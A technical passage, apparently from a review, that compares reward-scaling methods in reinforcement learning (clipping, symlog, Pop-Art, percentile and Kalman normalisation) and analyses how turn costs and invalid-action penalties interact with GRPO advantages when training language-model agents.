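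This was not true of the first version of DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). Its network averaged the bins on the logarithmic scale and then applied symexp, which again gives 0.59 for the gamble. Older code may use this order, so it is worth checking before copying the method.

Because the bins run up to $e^{20} - 1$, or about 485 million, small differences in probability can change the prediction a lot. If a new network gives all 255 bins roughly equal probability but the top bin 1% more than the bottom one, that difference alone adds about 19,000 to the prediction. Hafner and colleagues therefore start the last layer's weights at zero, so that the positive and negative bins cancel. They also add up the positive and negative bins separately, from small to large, to limit rounding errors.

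Percentile scaling deals with a different problem, which is how much the policy explores. Like many policy-gradient agents, DreamerV3 gets a small bonus for keeping its choices random, with a fixed weight of 0.0003. If returns are in the thousands, they swamp the bonus, and if returns are tiny, the bonus can swamp them. The code measures the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smooths it over time to get $S$, and trains the policy on

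$$\frac{G - V(s)}{\max(1, S)}$$

where $V(s)$ is the predicted return. If $S$ is 1,600, a return 160 points better than predicted counts as 0.1. Using percentiles keeps a few freak episodes from setting the scale.

The 1 in the denominator prevents small returns from being magnified. Before an agent finds its first reward, its returns may differ only by prediction noise of about 0.001, and dividing by their standard deviation would magnify this noise about a thousandfold. The drawback is that reward size still affects exploration below this threshold. An agent whose returns all lie within a range of 0.01 will explore more than one with the same rewards multiplied by 100.

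Hafner and colleagues removed one technique at a time on 14 tasks. The techniques that stabilise the world model mattered most, followed by scaling returns and then symexp two-hot. Each technique was critical for some tasks and made no difference to others.

### Adding the same devices to PPO

DreamerV3 combines so many ideas that it is hard to tell from its success how much any one of them helps. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) therefore added several of them to PPO, which has no world model. They used symlog, two-hot prediction and percentile scaling, along with two smaller changes that keep the value network close to a running average of itself and make 1% of action choices uniformly random.

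They tested all of these together and each one alone. For most, they also tested the full set with that one removed. The tests covered 57 Atari games with three random seeds and 35 simulated control tasks with five, and used over 10,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

On Atari with reward clipping, PPO scored about the same with all the techniques as with none. Without clipping, plain PPO did much worse. Adding all the techniques recovered most of the loss, but scores remained slightly below those of plain PPO with clipping. On the control tasks, where returns always lie between 0 and 1,000, the techniques made results worse.

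Symlog accounted for most of the improvement. Without clipping, adding it alone raised the Atari scores greatly, and it was the only technique whose removal from the full set lowered them. Percentile scaling and the two smaller techniques helped slightly without clipping but hurt slightly with it. Percentile scaling also needed retuning, because in the control tasks it could drive returns to zero when $S$ adapted too quickly.

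Two-hot prediction was disappointing, even with symlog. The choice of bins may be part of the reason. Without symlog or clipping, Sullivan and colleagues used 255 evenly spaced bins from -15,000 to 15,000, about 118 points apart. In a game where each reward is 1 point, most predictions then fall between the same few bins. They also used the 2023 version of the method, which undervalues gambles, so their result may not hold for the corrected version.

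Symlog helped despite the same bias, probably because of how PPO uses its value network. A DQN chooses the action with the highest predicted value, so undervaluing a gamble directly changes its behaviour. PPO mainly uses the predictions as a baseline to compare with actual returns, which the code doesn't compress.

### Clipping is still hard to beat on Atari

In tests by Schaul and colleagues, clipping gave a higher mean score than return-based scaling, Pop-Art and the square-root curve (without the $\varepsilon z$ term). All three alternatives brought the losses of different games closer together, return-based scaling most of all. A few games with enormous scores can dominate a mean, so the size of clipping's lead is uncertain, but clipping also did slightly better in the PPO tests.

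Both results suggest that the main reason to stop clipping is to give the agent the right objective. Better reward scaling is unlikely to raise scores across Atari as a whole for an agent that already trains well with clipped rewards, but having the right objective makes a large difference in a game like Bowling.

Agents can achieve top scores without reward clipping. On the 57 games with 200 million frames, DreamerV3 scored higher than MuZero, Rainbow and IQN, three strong earlier agents, over five runs per game. Much of this advantage comes from its world model, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of raw rewards. On the smaller benchmark of 26 games and 400,000 frames, Hafner and colleagues ranked another agent, EfficientZero, first. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses DreamerV3 as the representative agent of its kind and lists symlog targets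 among the features that stabilise its training.

### A Kalman filter in place of running averages

Policy-gradient code often subtracts a running mean from each return and divides by a running standard deviation. Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, replace these statistics with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. The filter keeps an estimate $x$ of the average return and a variance $P$, which expresses how uncertain that estimate is. For each new return $G$, it computes

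$$K = \frac{P + Q}{P + Q + R}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + K(G - x), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)(P + Q)$$

and the policy trains on $(G - x_{\text{new}})/\sqrt{P_{\text{new}} + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. $Q$ is how fast the designer expects the average to drift and $R$ is how noisy single returns are (neither is the Q-value or reward of earlier formulas). With $Q = 1$ and $R = 100$, $P$ settles at about 9.5. If a return is then 10 points above the estimate, $x$ moves up by about 1 and the normalised return is about 2.9.

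Xia and Li report faster and steadier training than with standard normalisation on two small control tasks, CartPole and LunarLander. They chose $Q$ and $R$ by grid search for each algorithm and task, although they present the method as needing little tuning.

The filter has a more basic weakness as a remedy for reward scale, which is that its divisor does not depend on the returns, because the formulas for $K$ and $P$ do not contain $G$. If a game's points all become 100 times as large, the normalised returns do too. Xia and Li also tried a version that estimates $R$ from recent errors, but this helps only partly. When $Q$ is much smaller than $R$, $P$ is roughly $\sqrt{QR}$, so returns 100 times as large still make the normalised returns about 10 times as large. The filter may well be a good way to track a drifting average, but one of the other methods is safer for returns of unknown size.

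### Choosing a method

The methods can be combined. DreamerV3, for example, uses two-hot prediction for its value network and percentile scaling for its policy. The table includes clipping for comparison.

| Method | What it preserves | What to tune | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-Art | The objective, and all predictions when the scale changes | Step size $\beta$ | The size of returns changes during training, without extreme single rewards |
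| Return-based scaling | The objective, with predictions in points | Almost nothing | One network learns several values of different sizes |
| Square-root curve $h$ | The best policy if outcomes are fixed | $\varepsilon$ | Q-learning with large rewards and little randomness |
| Symlog with a squared loss | The best policy if outcomes are fixed | Nothing | PPO without reward clipping |
| Symexp two-hot (2025 version) | Average returns, even with random outcomes | Range and number of bins | Random returns of unknown size |
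| Percentile scaling | The balance between reward and exploration, for return ranges above 1 | How fast $S$ adapts | A policy with a fixed bonus for randomness |
| Kalman filter | The relative size of returns, while its estimates are steady | $Q$ and $R$ | The size of returns is known but their average drifts |
| Reward clipping | The sign and number of whole-point rewards | Nothing | Rewards of similar size, or comparison with published Atari scores |

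## Training one agent on games with different reward scales

Yin and May expected clipping to make their agent independent of each game's scoring system, and so to help it generalize to other games. "Generalize" could mean three things:

- The same learning rate and other settings work on many games, each with its own network.
- One network learns many games at once.
- A network that has already trained on some games learns a new one faster.

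There is strong evidence that clipping helps when games share a network, weaker evidence that it helps when they share settings, and hardly any that it speeds up learning a new game.

### One set of settings for many games

Mnih and colleagues introduced clipping so that they could use the same settings for their first seven games. They made one exception for Space Invaders, where the agent skipped fewer frames to keep the lasers visible. In 2015 they extended the test to 49 games and trained a different network on each, according to the methods section, which kiiiiii123 (2020) reproduces in the blog post *Paper 35*.

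These results showed that the same settings can work on dozens of games when rewards are clipped. Neither paper reports the same agent trained on raw rewards, so the results do not show that clipping was necessary. They also do not show that skill transfers between games, because every network started from scratch. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on one game could not play another well.

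Games can also share settings without reward clipping. As described earlier, Pohlen et al. and van Hasselt et al. trained on raw rewards across dozens of games by handling scale in other ways, and the single-game agent that Schaul et al. trained with Adam needed hardly any extra scaling.

### Multiplying MinAtar rewards by a constant

A cleaner test of shared settings keeps the game fixed and changes only the size of its rewards. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied every reward in Breakout and Freeway by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100, using the versions from MinAtar, a set of small, simplified Atari games. This scaling leaves the best policy unchanged, but a neural network's training can still depend on the scale, as *After Cooperation Is Learned* (2026) points out. Any drop in performance therefore comes from the learning process.

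Luo mainly studied Disco103, an update rule that earlier researchers found by computer instead of designing by hand. The rule is a neural network that takes in the agent's recent experience and outputs targets for the agent to train on. It keeps a memory between updates and uses running averages to help it adjust to the size of the errors. The agent's values also go through a square-root curve like that of Pohlen and colleagues, so the system has several ways to handle scale.

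Luo compared the full rule with A2C and with two variants, one that reset the memory to zero after every update and one that froze the running averages after the first update. Luo planned eight runs per setting, divided the results by the multiplier, and counted a multiplier as usable if the agent kept at least 80% of its performance at the original scale.

| Learning method | Usable multipliers in Breakout | Usable multipliers in Freeway |
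|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 0.01 to 100 | 1 to 100 |
| Disco103 with frozen averages | 0.01 to 100 | 1 to 100 |
| Disco103 with its memory reset | 0.01 to 100 | Too weak at the original scale to judge |
| A2C | 0.1 to 100 | 1 to 10 |

Reward scale had little effect in Breakout, where even A2C kept 77% of its performance at a multiplier of 0.01, just below the threshold. Smaller rewards reduced performance far more in Freeway, where the player earns a point only by crossing a busy road. At 0.01, Disco103 kept about 17% of its performance and A2C kept 0.3%. The Disco103 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 81%.

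An agent can therefore tolerate a wide range of reward sizes without clipping, but this depends on the game and on whether the rewards are too large or too small. Clipping to [-1, 1] would not have helped with the small rewards in Freeway. A crossing is worth 1 point, so multipliers of 0.1 and 0.01 give rewards that are already within that range. Sign clipping would have turned these rewards back into 1.

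Luo found a similar asymmetry in Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 on a scale where random play is 0 and perfect play is 1, and adding Pop-Art raised the score to 0.996. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, A2C stayed near zero with or without Pop-Art. A2C's fixed bonus for keeping its choices random may have outweighed such small rewards, but Luo did not test this.

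In Catch, the full Disco103 rule scored at least 0.8 at every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000, but with its memory reset, it did so only at multipliers of 1 and above.

Each of these runs used one game and one multiplier, so they don't show how a network learns from large and small rewards together. The games are also tiny, and when Luo tried full Atari Pong, none of the 30 runs improved by as much as two points.

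### How one game can dominate a shared network

Suppose that one network has to learn two games. Game A pays 1 point every 100 steps and game B pays 100 points every 100 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average return is about 1 in game A and 100 in game B. If the network starts by predicting 0 for both, the typical errors and losses are:

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 100 |
| Squared loss | 1 | 10,000 |
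| Share of the total loss | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Relative pull on a shared weight | 1 | 100 |

The last row assumes that both games' predictions are equally sensitive to the weight. If increasing the weight would improve the predictions for game A and decreasing it would improve those for game B, the combined pull is 1 - 100 = -99, so the weight moves almost exactly as it would without game A. Game A has an equal influence only once the network predicts game B to within 1 point, or 1% of its average return, which may never happen if game B involves any luck.

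Adam handles differences in reward scale well when each game has its own network, but it doesn't solve this problem in a shared network. Adam divides each update by the gradient size, which in a shared network depends mostly on game B. It therefore shrinks both games' contributions by the same factor, and their ratio stays at 1 to 100. This probably explains why return-based scaling helped only the ten-output agent that Schaul and colleagues trained.

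The imbalance between real games can be far larger. When Schaul and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games with raw rewards, the average loss was below 0.01 in a few games and above 10,000 in a few others.

Clipping fixes the imbalance between games A and B, because both then give a reward of 1 every 100 steps. It doesn't change the rewards in a game C that gives 1 point on every step, so game C dominates game A just as game B did before clipping.

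### One agent for 57 Atari games

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one agent on 57 Atari games at once. They used IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to one central learner, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. The updates to both grow in proportion to the returns, so a game with large returns has too much influence on both.

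Hessel and colleagues gave the value network a separate output for each game, with its own Pop-Art mean and standard deviation. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5 in game A and 50 in game B, an error of 1 in A and an error of 100 in B both become 2 after scaling. They scaled the policy updates in the same way. The policy had one set of outputs for all games and did not receive the game's identity as input, so it had to identify the game from the screen.

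The statistics need to keep changing because returns grow as the agent improves. In Crazy Climber the mean rose above 2,500, while in Bowling it never passed 15. In Crazy Climber and Q\*bert, the statistics changed by several orders of magnitude during training. A fixed divisor for each game would therefore be wrong for much of training.

The table gives the median score across the 57 games, on the scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. Hessel and colleagues tested each agent from randomised starts and from starting points taken from human play.

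| Agent | Rewards in training | Random starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | Clipped | 59.7% | 28.5% |
| IMPALA | Raw | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | Clipped | 110.7% | 101.5% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | Raw | 107.0% | 93.7% |

This is the best evidence that clipping helps one agent learn several games. Without clipping, plain IMPALA learned nothing on at least half of the games. A badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain this failure, because Hessel and colleagues tuned the learning rate and several other settings automatically during training, using 24 copies of each agent.

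Pop-Art worked much better than clipping. Adding clipping to Pop-Art raised the score by only 3.7 points from random starts, from 107.0% to 110.7%, and by 7.8 points from human starts. Hessel and colleagues do not report repeated Atari experiments, so these differences could be noise. Their text also gives the 107.0% score as 101%. The gain from 59.7% to 110.7% when Pop-Art was added is more informative, because both agents trained on clipped rewards. It fits their argument that clipping does not remove differences between games in how often they give rewards and how well the agent plays them.

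The separate value outputs could have caused part of this gain by making the network larger. To check, Hessel and colleagues trained IMPALA with separate outputs but no normalisation. This version did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, both with and without reward clipping.

They also trained agents on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. Pop-Art raised the average score on the training tasks from 60.6% to 73.5%, with each task's score capped at 100%. They repeated this experiment three times, and the agent with Pop-Art did better each time.

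These results favour using a separate reward scale for each game when training one network on several text games. Clipping is a simpler fallback that works best when the games give rewards about equally often.

### Clipped rewards in later multi-game agents

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recordings of 41 Atari games. It learned to predict the next item in a sequence of screens, future returns, actions and rewards. To play, it first picked a return that was high but plausible in the current position, then an action likely to lead to it.

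The recordings contained clipped rewards, and Lee and colleagues turned each one into -1, 0 or 1. They sorted the returns into whole-number steps from -20 to 100. The network treated each step as a category, so predicting a return of 80 instead of 2 did not automatically produce a larger loss. Clipping therefore had a different purpose than in IMPALA, which was to let games with very different scores share a small set of values. It also made the agent aim for many rewards instead of large ones.

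The agent averaged 126% of human level, excluding the best and worst quarters of the games, compared with 101% for the play in the recordings. Agents trained on a single game still did best. Lee and colleagues trained the model only once and did not compare clipped with raw rewards, so the result shows that an agent trained on clipped rewards can play many games well, but not that clipping helped.

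*Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) describes a related agent that learned 20 Atari games from recordings, with the same three reward values and the same range of returns. If recordings store only clipped rewards, anyone who trains on them has to use those rewards, which may have helped keep clipping in use.

Atari research still used reward clipping in 2026, for example in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*. It is less clear whether the newest multi-game agents do, because designers can now use alternatives such as per-game normalisation and category-based losses.

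### Reusing part of a network in a new game

Narasimhan and colleagues tested whether an agent could use what it had learned in one text game to learn another faster. Their four-room house game gave the player instructions. For example, a player told "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now" had to go to the kitchen and eat an apple. The agent's network had an encoder that turned the text into a list of numbers and an action scorer that turned those numbers into Q-values.

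The second game had the same rooms in different places, with different connections between them. A new agent started with a copy of the trained encoder and an untrained action scorer. It reached the best policy almost 20 epochs before an agent that started from scratch. With 50 training episodes per epoch and at most 20 steps per episode, that saved up to 20,000 steps.

This is probably because the text meant the same thing in both houses. After training in the first house, the encoder had placed words such as "pizza", "kitchen" and "hungry" close together. The new agent still had to learn the new map, but not which words were related.

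Reward scale probably did not affect transfer between the two houses. Narasimhan and colleagues report no change to the rewards between them, and even the best average total reward in the first house was below 1, so clipping to [-1, 1] would probably have changed nothing. Total rewards were very different in their larger fantasy game, where their best agent averaged -11.33, but they did not test transfer between that game and the house.

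Lee and colleagues report that their model also learned new games quickly from a small amount of data. They held back five games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, and then trained the model further on each. Here too, they had no version trained on raw rewards for comparison.

An experiment by Luo comes closer to the question, because it varied the reward scale between the old task and the new one. Luo copied the memory of the Disco103 rule from one training run into another, where the agent's own network started from scratch. Both runs used Catch. In the new run, the rewards were multiplied by 0.001. The memory came from a run with either the same multiplier or a multiplier of 1,000:

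| Source of the memory | Score if the memory could keep changing | Score if Luo restored it after every update |
|---|---|---|
| Run with the same reward scale | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Run with rewards a million times as large | 0.53 | 0.02 |

A memory from the wrong scale can therefore do harm, but much less if it can adapt. The 0.53 has a wide interval, from 0.20 to 0.87. When the new run had the large rewards instead, the agent scored above 0.99 with either memory. The experiment used no clipping and transferred only the update rule's memory, so it does not show what would happen to a reused text encoder.

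Clipping could plausibly help such an encoder by limiting the first errors in a new game. If returns are around 1 in the old game and 100 in the new one, those errors will be large without clipping, and the resulting updates could damage the encoder before the new action scorer has adapted. However, clipping could also hurt the final score if the new game requires the agent to tell large rewards from small ones.

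None of these experiments varies only the clipping and measures how much faster an agent learns a new game. No such study turned up, although a dedicated search might find one. A suitable test would train an encoder on one text game and reuse it in another whose rewards are 1, 10 or 100 times as large, with and without clipping, and compare the results with agents trained from scratch under each condition. Without that comparison, faster learning with clipping could come from easier training in the new game rather than from anything the agent learned in the old one.

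## Turn costs and invalid-action penalties for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command, a search query or another tool call. It reads the reply and continues until it gives a final answer or runs out of turns. The reward often comes only at the end, as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Designers then face the problem that Yin and May had in Zork, and they use the same remedies: a cost per turn, a penalty for malformed or refused calls, and a limit on the total.

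In a DQN, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the Q-value of the penalised action by about 0.1. But many algorithms for language models do not estimate Q-values. They compare several responses to the same prompt, which can cancel a penalty or make a small one as strong as a large one.

### How a group of responses turns rewards into updates

The best-known algorithm of this kind is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, used it to train a model that answers questions with the help of a search engine. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, each of them a complete attempt with all its turns. A response with reward $r_i$ gets the group-relative advantage

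$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the response gets this same advantage. Training makes the tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. One refused call in a long attempt therefore counts against everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the good moves.

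Some versions of the algorithm subtract the mean but skip the division. The table shows the advantages with and without the division for groups of four responses. A response gets 1 for success and loses either 0.1 or 1 if it contains a refused call.

| Rewards | Mean subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, -0.1 | 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, -0.075 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, -1.73 |
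| 0, 0, 0, -1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, -0.75 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, -1.73 |
| 1, 0, 0, -0.1 | 0.775, -0.225, -0.225, -0.325 | 1.72, -0.50, -0.50, -0.72 |
| -0.1, -0.1, -0.1, -0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first two rows all four responses fail, and the division removes the effect of the penalty's size. If the agent explores too little, cutting the penalty from 1 to 0.1 changes nothing in such groups. The three failures without a penalty get a positive advantage, so if doing nothing was one of them, training makes it more likely. The penalty can therefore stop exploration, as it did in the small games described earlier. This effect is strongest at the start of training, when most groups contain only failures.

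In the third row, which includes a success, the penalty keeps roughly its intended size, and the failure with the refused call is only a little worse than the other failures.

In the last row, every response makes the same mistake, so the penalty has no effect. A model that always formats its search calls wrongly learns nothing from a penalty until one of its responses happens to get the format right.

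*Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) leaves out the division so that differences in reward keep their size. This is sensible whenever the reward contains a small penalty, but it only partly solves the problem. If nearly every group fails for a long stretch of training, the penalty is the only source of gradients, and an optimizer such as Adam scales small gradients up. The penalty's effect stays small only if other groups in the same period contain successes.

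### Costs that cancel and costs that survive

Subtracting the same fixed cost from the reward of every response in the group has no effect. The reward in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a cost. The paper trains language models on a game in which each player sees part of a table of ratings, and the team has to find the option with the highest total. The players take turns sending messages, which can report ratings and ask for one that is missing. At each turn the model writes 16 candidate messages. The code scores them all and picks one at random to continue the game.

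Part of the score concerns the decision to ask for a rating:

$$r = v - 0.05 - 0.10\,b - 0.10\,u$$

Here $v$ is the value of a valid request, $b$ is 1 if the request is invalid (for example, because the player already has the rating), and $u$ is 1 if the player leaves a teammate's answerable request unanswered. Suppose 15 candidates ask for nothing and score -0.05, while one makes an invalid request and scores -0.15. After subtracting the mean, their advantages are about 0.006 and -0.094. These advantages would be the same without the 0.05 deduction. Chen and colleagues point this out and add that the deduction therefore does not discourage speaking or long messages.

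They also treat any candidate within 0.03 of the best score as equal to the best, so this rule alone could erase a penalty of 0.02. The tolerance removes small differences that dividing by the standard deviation would magnify.

Their penalty for reporting ratings still has an effect. Each reported rating lowers the score by 0.01, and an invented one lowers it by a further 0.04. The code does not subtract the group mean from these scores, and it applies them only to the words that make the report. Repeating something that everyone knows therefore counts against those words, even if most of the other candidates repeat it too. The penalty disappears only when all the candidates in a group have identical report scores, because the code then sets those scores to zero.

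The cost may not have taught the models to avoid repetition in general. In conversations on three other tasks, Chen and colleagues found repeated steps in 85.1% before training and 85.6% after. The share in which the agents did not recognise when to stop rose from 18.5% to 22.4%. Players in the training game cannot end the discussion early, so the models had no chance to learn when to stop. No version was trained without the costs, so their effect is unknown.

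Potential-based shaping also cancels out if the algorithm gives the whole attempt a single advantage. As shown earlier, its terms add up to minus the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every attempt at the same prompt. It can therefore help only an algorithm that assigns credit turn by turn.

### Costs that grow with the number of turns

A cost of $c$ per turn does not cancel, because responses differ in length. If response $i$ earns $s_i$ for its result and takes $n_i$ turns, subtracting the means leaves

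$$A_i = (s_i - \bar{s}) - c\,(n_i - \bar{n})$$

so the model pays only for the turns by which it exceeds the group's average. If all the responses take 30 turns, none of them pays anything, however wasteful 30 turns may be.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes the same problem as before. If four responses all succeed, in 4, 6, 8 and 10 turns, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, -0.45 and -1.34, whether the turn cost is 0.1 or 0.001. With no turn cost, the advantages in a group with two successes and two failures are 1 and -1. So the update on an easy task can push harder towards using fewer turns than the update on a moderately difficult task pushes towards succeeding.

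On a hard task, where all four responses fail after 4, 6, 8 and 10 turns, the one that stopped first gets an advantage of 1.34. This is another form of the bonus for ending an episode early. A natural fix is to apply the turn penalty only when the response succeeds, and to keep the total penalty below 1 so that a slow success still scores higher than a failure. All failures then get a reward of 0, so stopping early brings no advantage. This fix should matter most on hard tasks, but none of the experiments in this section tests it.

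Costs per token behave in the same way, but the version of GRPO that Wang and colleagues use also averages over the tokens of each response. A failure with an advantage of -1 puts -0.01 on each token if it has 100 tokens, but only -0.001 if it has 1,000. Long failures therefore lose little probability per token, and wrong answers can grow longer even though longer responses earn no extra reward. If responses are growing, this averaging is worth checking before adding a length cost. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem for their request scores by giving the relevant words the same total weight, however many there are.

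### Charging for the use of expensive tools

Lu and Kankanhalli tested a cost that depends on which tool the agent uses. Their agent receives a stream of questions. For each one it can answer directly, or first train a small add-on to the underlying model with one of five methods, or load an add-on that it made for an earlier question. Training an add-on can take far more computation than answering. If it takes $m$ times as much, the agent pays

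$$\lambda \log_{10}(1 + m)$$

A method with $m = 1{,}000$ costs 0.3 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1.2 at $\lambda = 0.4$, while a right answer earns 1.

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.4 increased the share of direct answers from 11.8% to 39.8% and cut the computation used by add-ons by 35.5%. The middle settings, 0.1 and 0.2, look best because they saved about 30% of the computation. Their average score was also slightly higher than at $\lambda = 0$, so some of the tool use there was evidently wasted.

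The agent cut its use of one expensive method from 21.3 times per evaluation to 11.7 and used an inexpensive one slightly more. A flat per-turn penalty could not have produced this shift, because it penalizes both methods equally.

Lu and Kankanhalli first trained the agent on demonstrations filtered using the same cost, so the result does not come from the reward alone. Higher settings can also discourage the agent from using a method it needs. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the cost of the method in the example above exceeds the value of the answer, so an agent that considers only the current question should avoid that method even when no other would work.

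### A small, capped penalty for refused actions

The same agent sometimes tried to load an add-on that did not exist, or to train one before it had the necessary material. The environment rejected these actions, returned an error message and let the agent continue. Without a penalty, an attempt with three rejected actions and a correct answer received the same reward as a correct attempt with none.

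Lu and Kankanhalli added a penalty with a weight of 0.15. Each refusal counts as 0.5 before weighting, up to a total of 2, so the agent loses 0.075 per refusal and at most 0.30 per attempt. A right answer after many refusals still beats a wrong answer after none. They compared agents trained with and without the penalty, and counted how often an agent used up all six of the actions it had for a question:

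| | Average score | Attempts that used all six actions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.467 ± 0.027 | 21.20% ± 0.59 |
| Penalty | 0.510 ± 0.012 | 13.33% ± 2.07 |

The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs. The drop in exhausted budgets is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain in score is less certain but probably real.

The demonstrations had already taught the agent to complete tasks, so it could earn the reward for success from the start. The algorithm also did not divide by the standard deviation. Both conditions make a penalty less likely to outweigh everything else.

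Better demonstrations helped about as much as the penalty did. In another comparison, Lu and Kankanhalli kept the penalty and changed only the weight given to the words that specify an action in the first stage of training. Weighting these words four times as heavily as the agent's reasoning, instead of equally, cut invalid actions in the final agent from 4.08% to 1.72% and raised the score from 0.464 to 0.510. When a model has not yet learned the format of a tool call, it makes sense to teach the format before penalising mistakes.

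### Why one tenth was too much and one hundredth too little

Dupty and colleagues tried three sizes for their penalty on repeated replies. A penalty of 1/10 of the reward for success destabilised training, 1/100 did no better than the baseline, and 1/40 gave a clear improvement. They report this in a single sentence, without scores. They trained their agent using PPO with a separate value estimate, so no group comparison cancelled out the size of the penalty.

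Their training records suggest why the sizes behaved so differently. Early in training, an agent without the penalty took about 47 steps per episode, and about 70% of the replies repeated earlier ones. That makes roughly 33 penalties per episode:

| Penalty per repeat, as a share of the reward for success | Total for 33 repeats |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.3 |
| 1/40 | 0.8 |
| 1/100 | 0.3 |

With a penalty of 1/10 per repeat, an early episode that ended in success would still have had a strongly negative return. At 1/40, the reward for success roughly offset the penalties for repeats. The total penalty then fell as the agent improved, to about 0.3 after 100 training steps. A designer can estimate the early total before training by running the untrained agent for a few dozen episodes and counting the penalties it would receive. It is safer to choose a penalty size that keeps this total below the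 reward for success.

Dupty and colleagues compared their fully trained agent with one they had trained using a group-based algorithm and no penalty. In familiar rooms, 97.4% of the penalised agent's actions were valid, against 98.0% of the other agent's. However, only a quarter of the penalised agent's invalid actions exactly repeated a command that had already failed in the same episode, compared with half of the other agent's. This fits a rule that does not penalise the first failure. Since the two agents learned with different algorithms, the penalty may not explain all of the difference.

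### Penalising poor searches

Penalties for tool errors can improve an agent's behavior and still lower its final score, as Wang and colleagues found with their search agent. In 23.36% of its attempts, a model trained only on whether its final answer was right skipped the search, sent the same query twice, or wrote a query that the search engine could not use.

They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the agent earned 1 if the documents it found contained the right answer. In the second, it earned 1 for giving the right answer. In one variant, an attempt in the first stage also lost 0.2 if it included a poor search, such as a duplicate or invalid query. The results are for a model with 3 billion parameters, tested on seven sets of questions:

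| | Poor searches after stage one | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 14.6% | 0.363 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 5.09% | 0.347 |

The penalty had its intended effect, but the penalised agent's final score was lower on six of the seven sets and equal on the other. After about 40 steps of the first stage, it also found the right documents less often than the other agent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the penalty restricted its search.

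Their algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which may explain why a penalty of 0.2 was enough to do this. Suppose five responses all find the answer, but one sends the same query twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, and the advantages are 0.5 for the first four and -2 for the fifth. If the fifth response had found nothing and earned 0, its advantage would also have been -2, so in such a group a duplicate query is penalized as heavily as a failed search. The safest response is to search once and stop, which is poor training for questions that need several searches.

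The penalty was also unnecessary. In the agent trained without it, poor searches fell to 6.96% during the second stage, when only the right answer earned a reward. The drop in score from 0.363 to 0.347 is small, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the evidence that the penalty did harm is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help.

### A penalty that mattered for one model and not for another

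Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to turn a written description of a business process into a diagram. This is a task with a single output and no turns, but it isolates the penalty for malformed output unusually well. A valid diagram earned the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for following the rules of the notation, for readability and for matching the description. An invalid one earned either -1 or 0. The table shows the results for two models that had first learned from examples:

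| Model | Reward if invalid | Rules | Readability | Match | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | -1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | -1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |

The penalty made no measurable difference for Llama. Without the penalty, Qwen produced diagrams with nearly the same simple structure for every description. The diagrams were easy to read but broke about a quarter of the rules.

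Before reinforcement learning, only 36 of Llama's 105 diagrams were valid, compared with 78 of Qwen's. These counts contradict Rombach and colleagues' explanation that the penalty made little difference to Llama because it rarely produced invalid diagrams even before that stage. Rombach and colleagues also suggest that the penalty kept Qwen's diagrams varied, because different descriptions need different valid structures. But the repeated structure was valid 104 times out of 105, so a model could also have avoided the penalty by using that structure.

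Another explanation is the group comparison, in which their algorithm also divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains three valid diagrams with rewards of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 and one invalid diagram. The invalid one gets an advantage of -1.73 whether its reward is -1 or 0, which would explain why Llama learned to avoid invalid diagrams equally well in both cases. But the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid diagrams is 0.05 with the penalty and 0.11 without it, so removing the penalty roughly doubles the influence of small differences in quality. For Qwen, the easiest way to gain quality may have been to simplify, and the stronger incentive could have made it settle on a single structure before it learned the rules. Rombach and colleagues did not test this.

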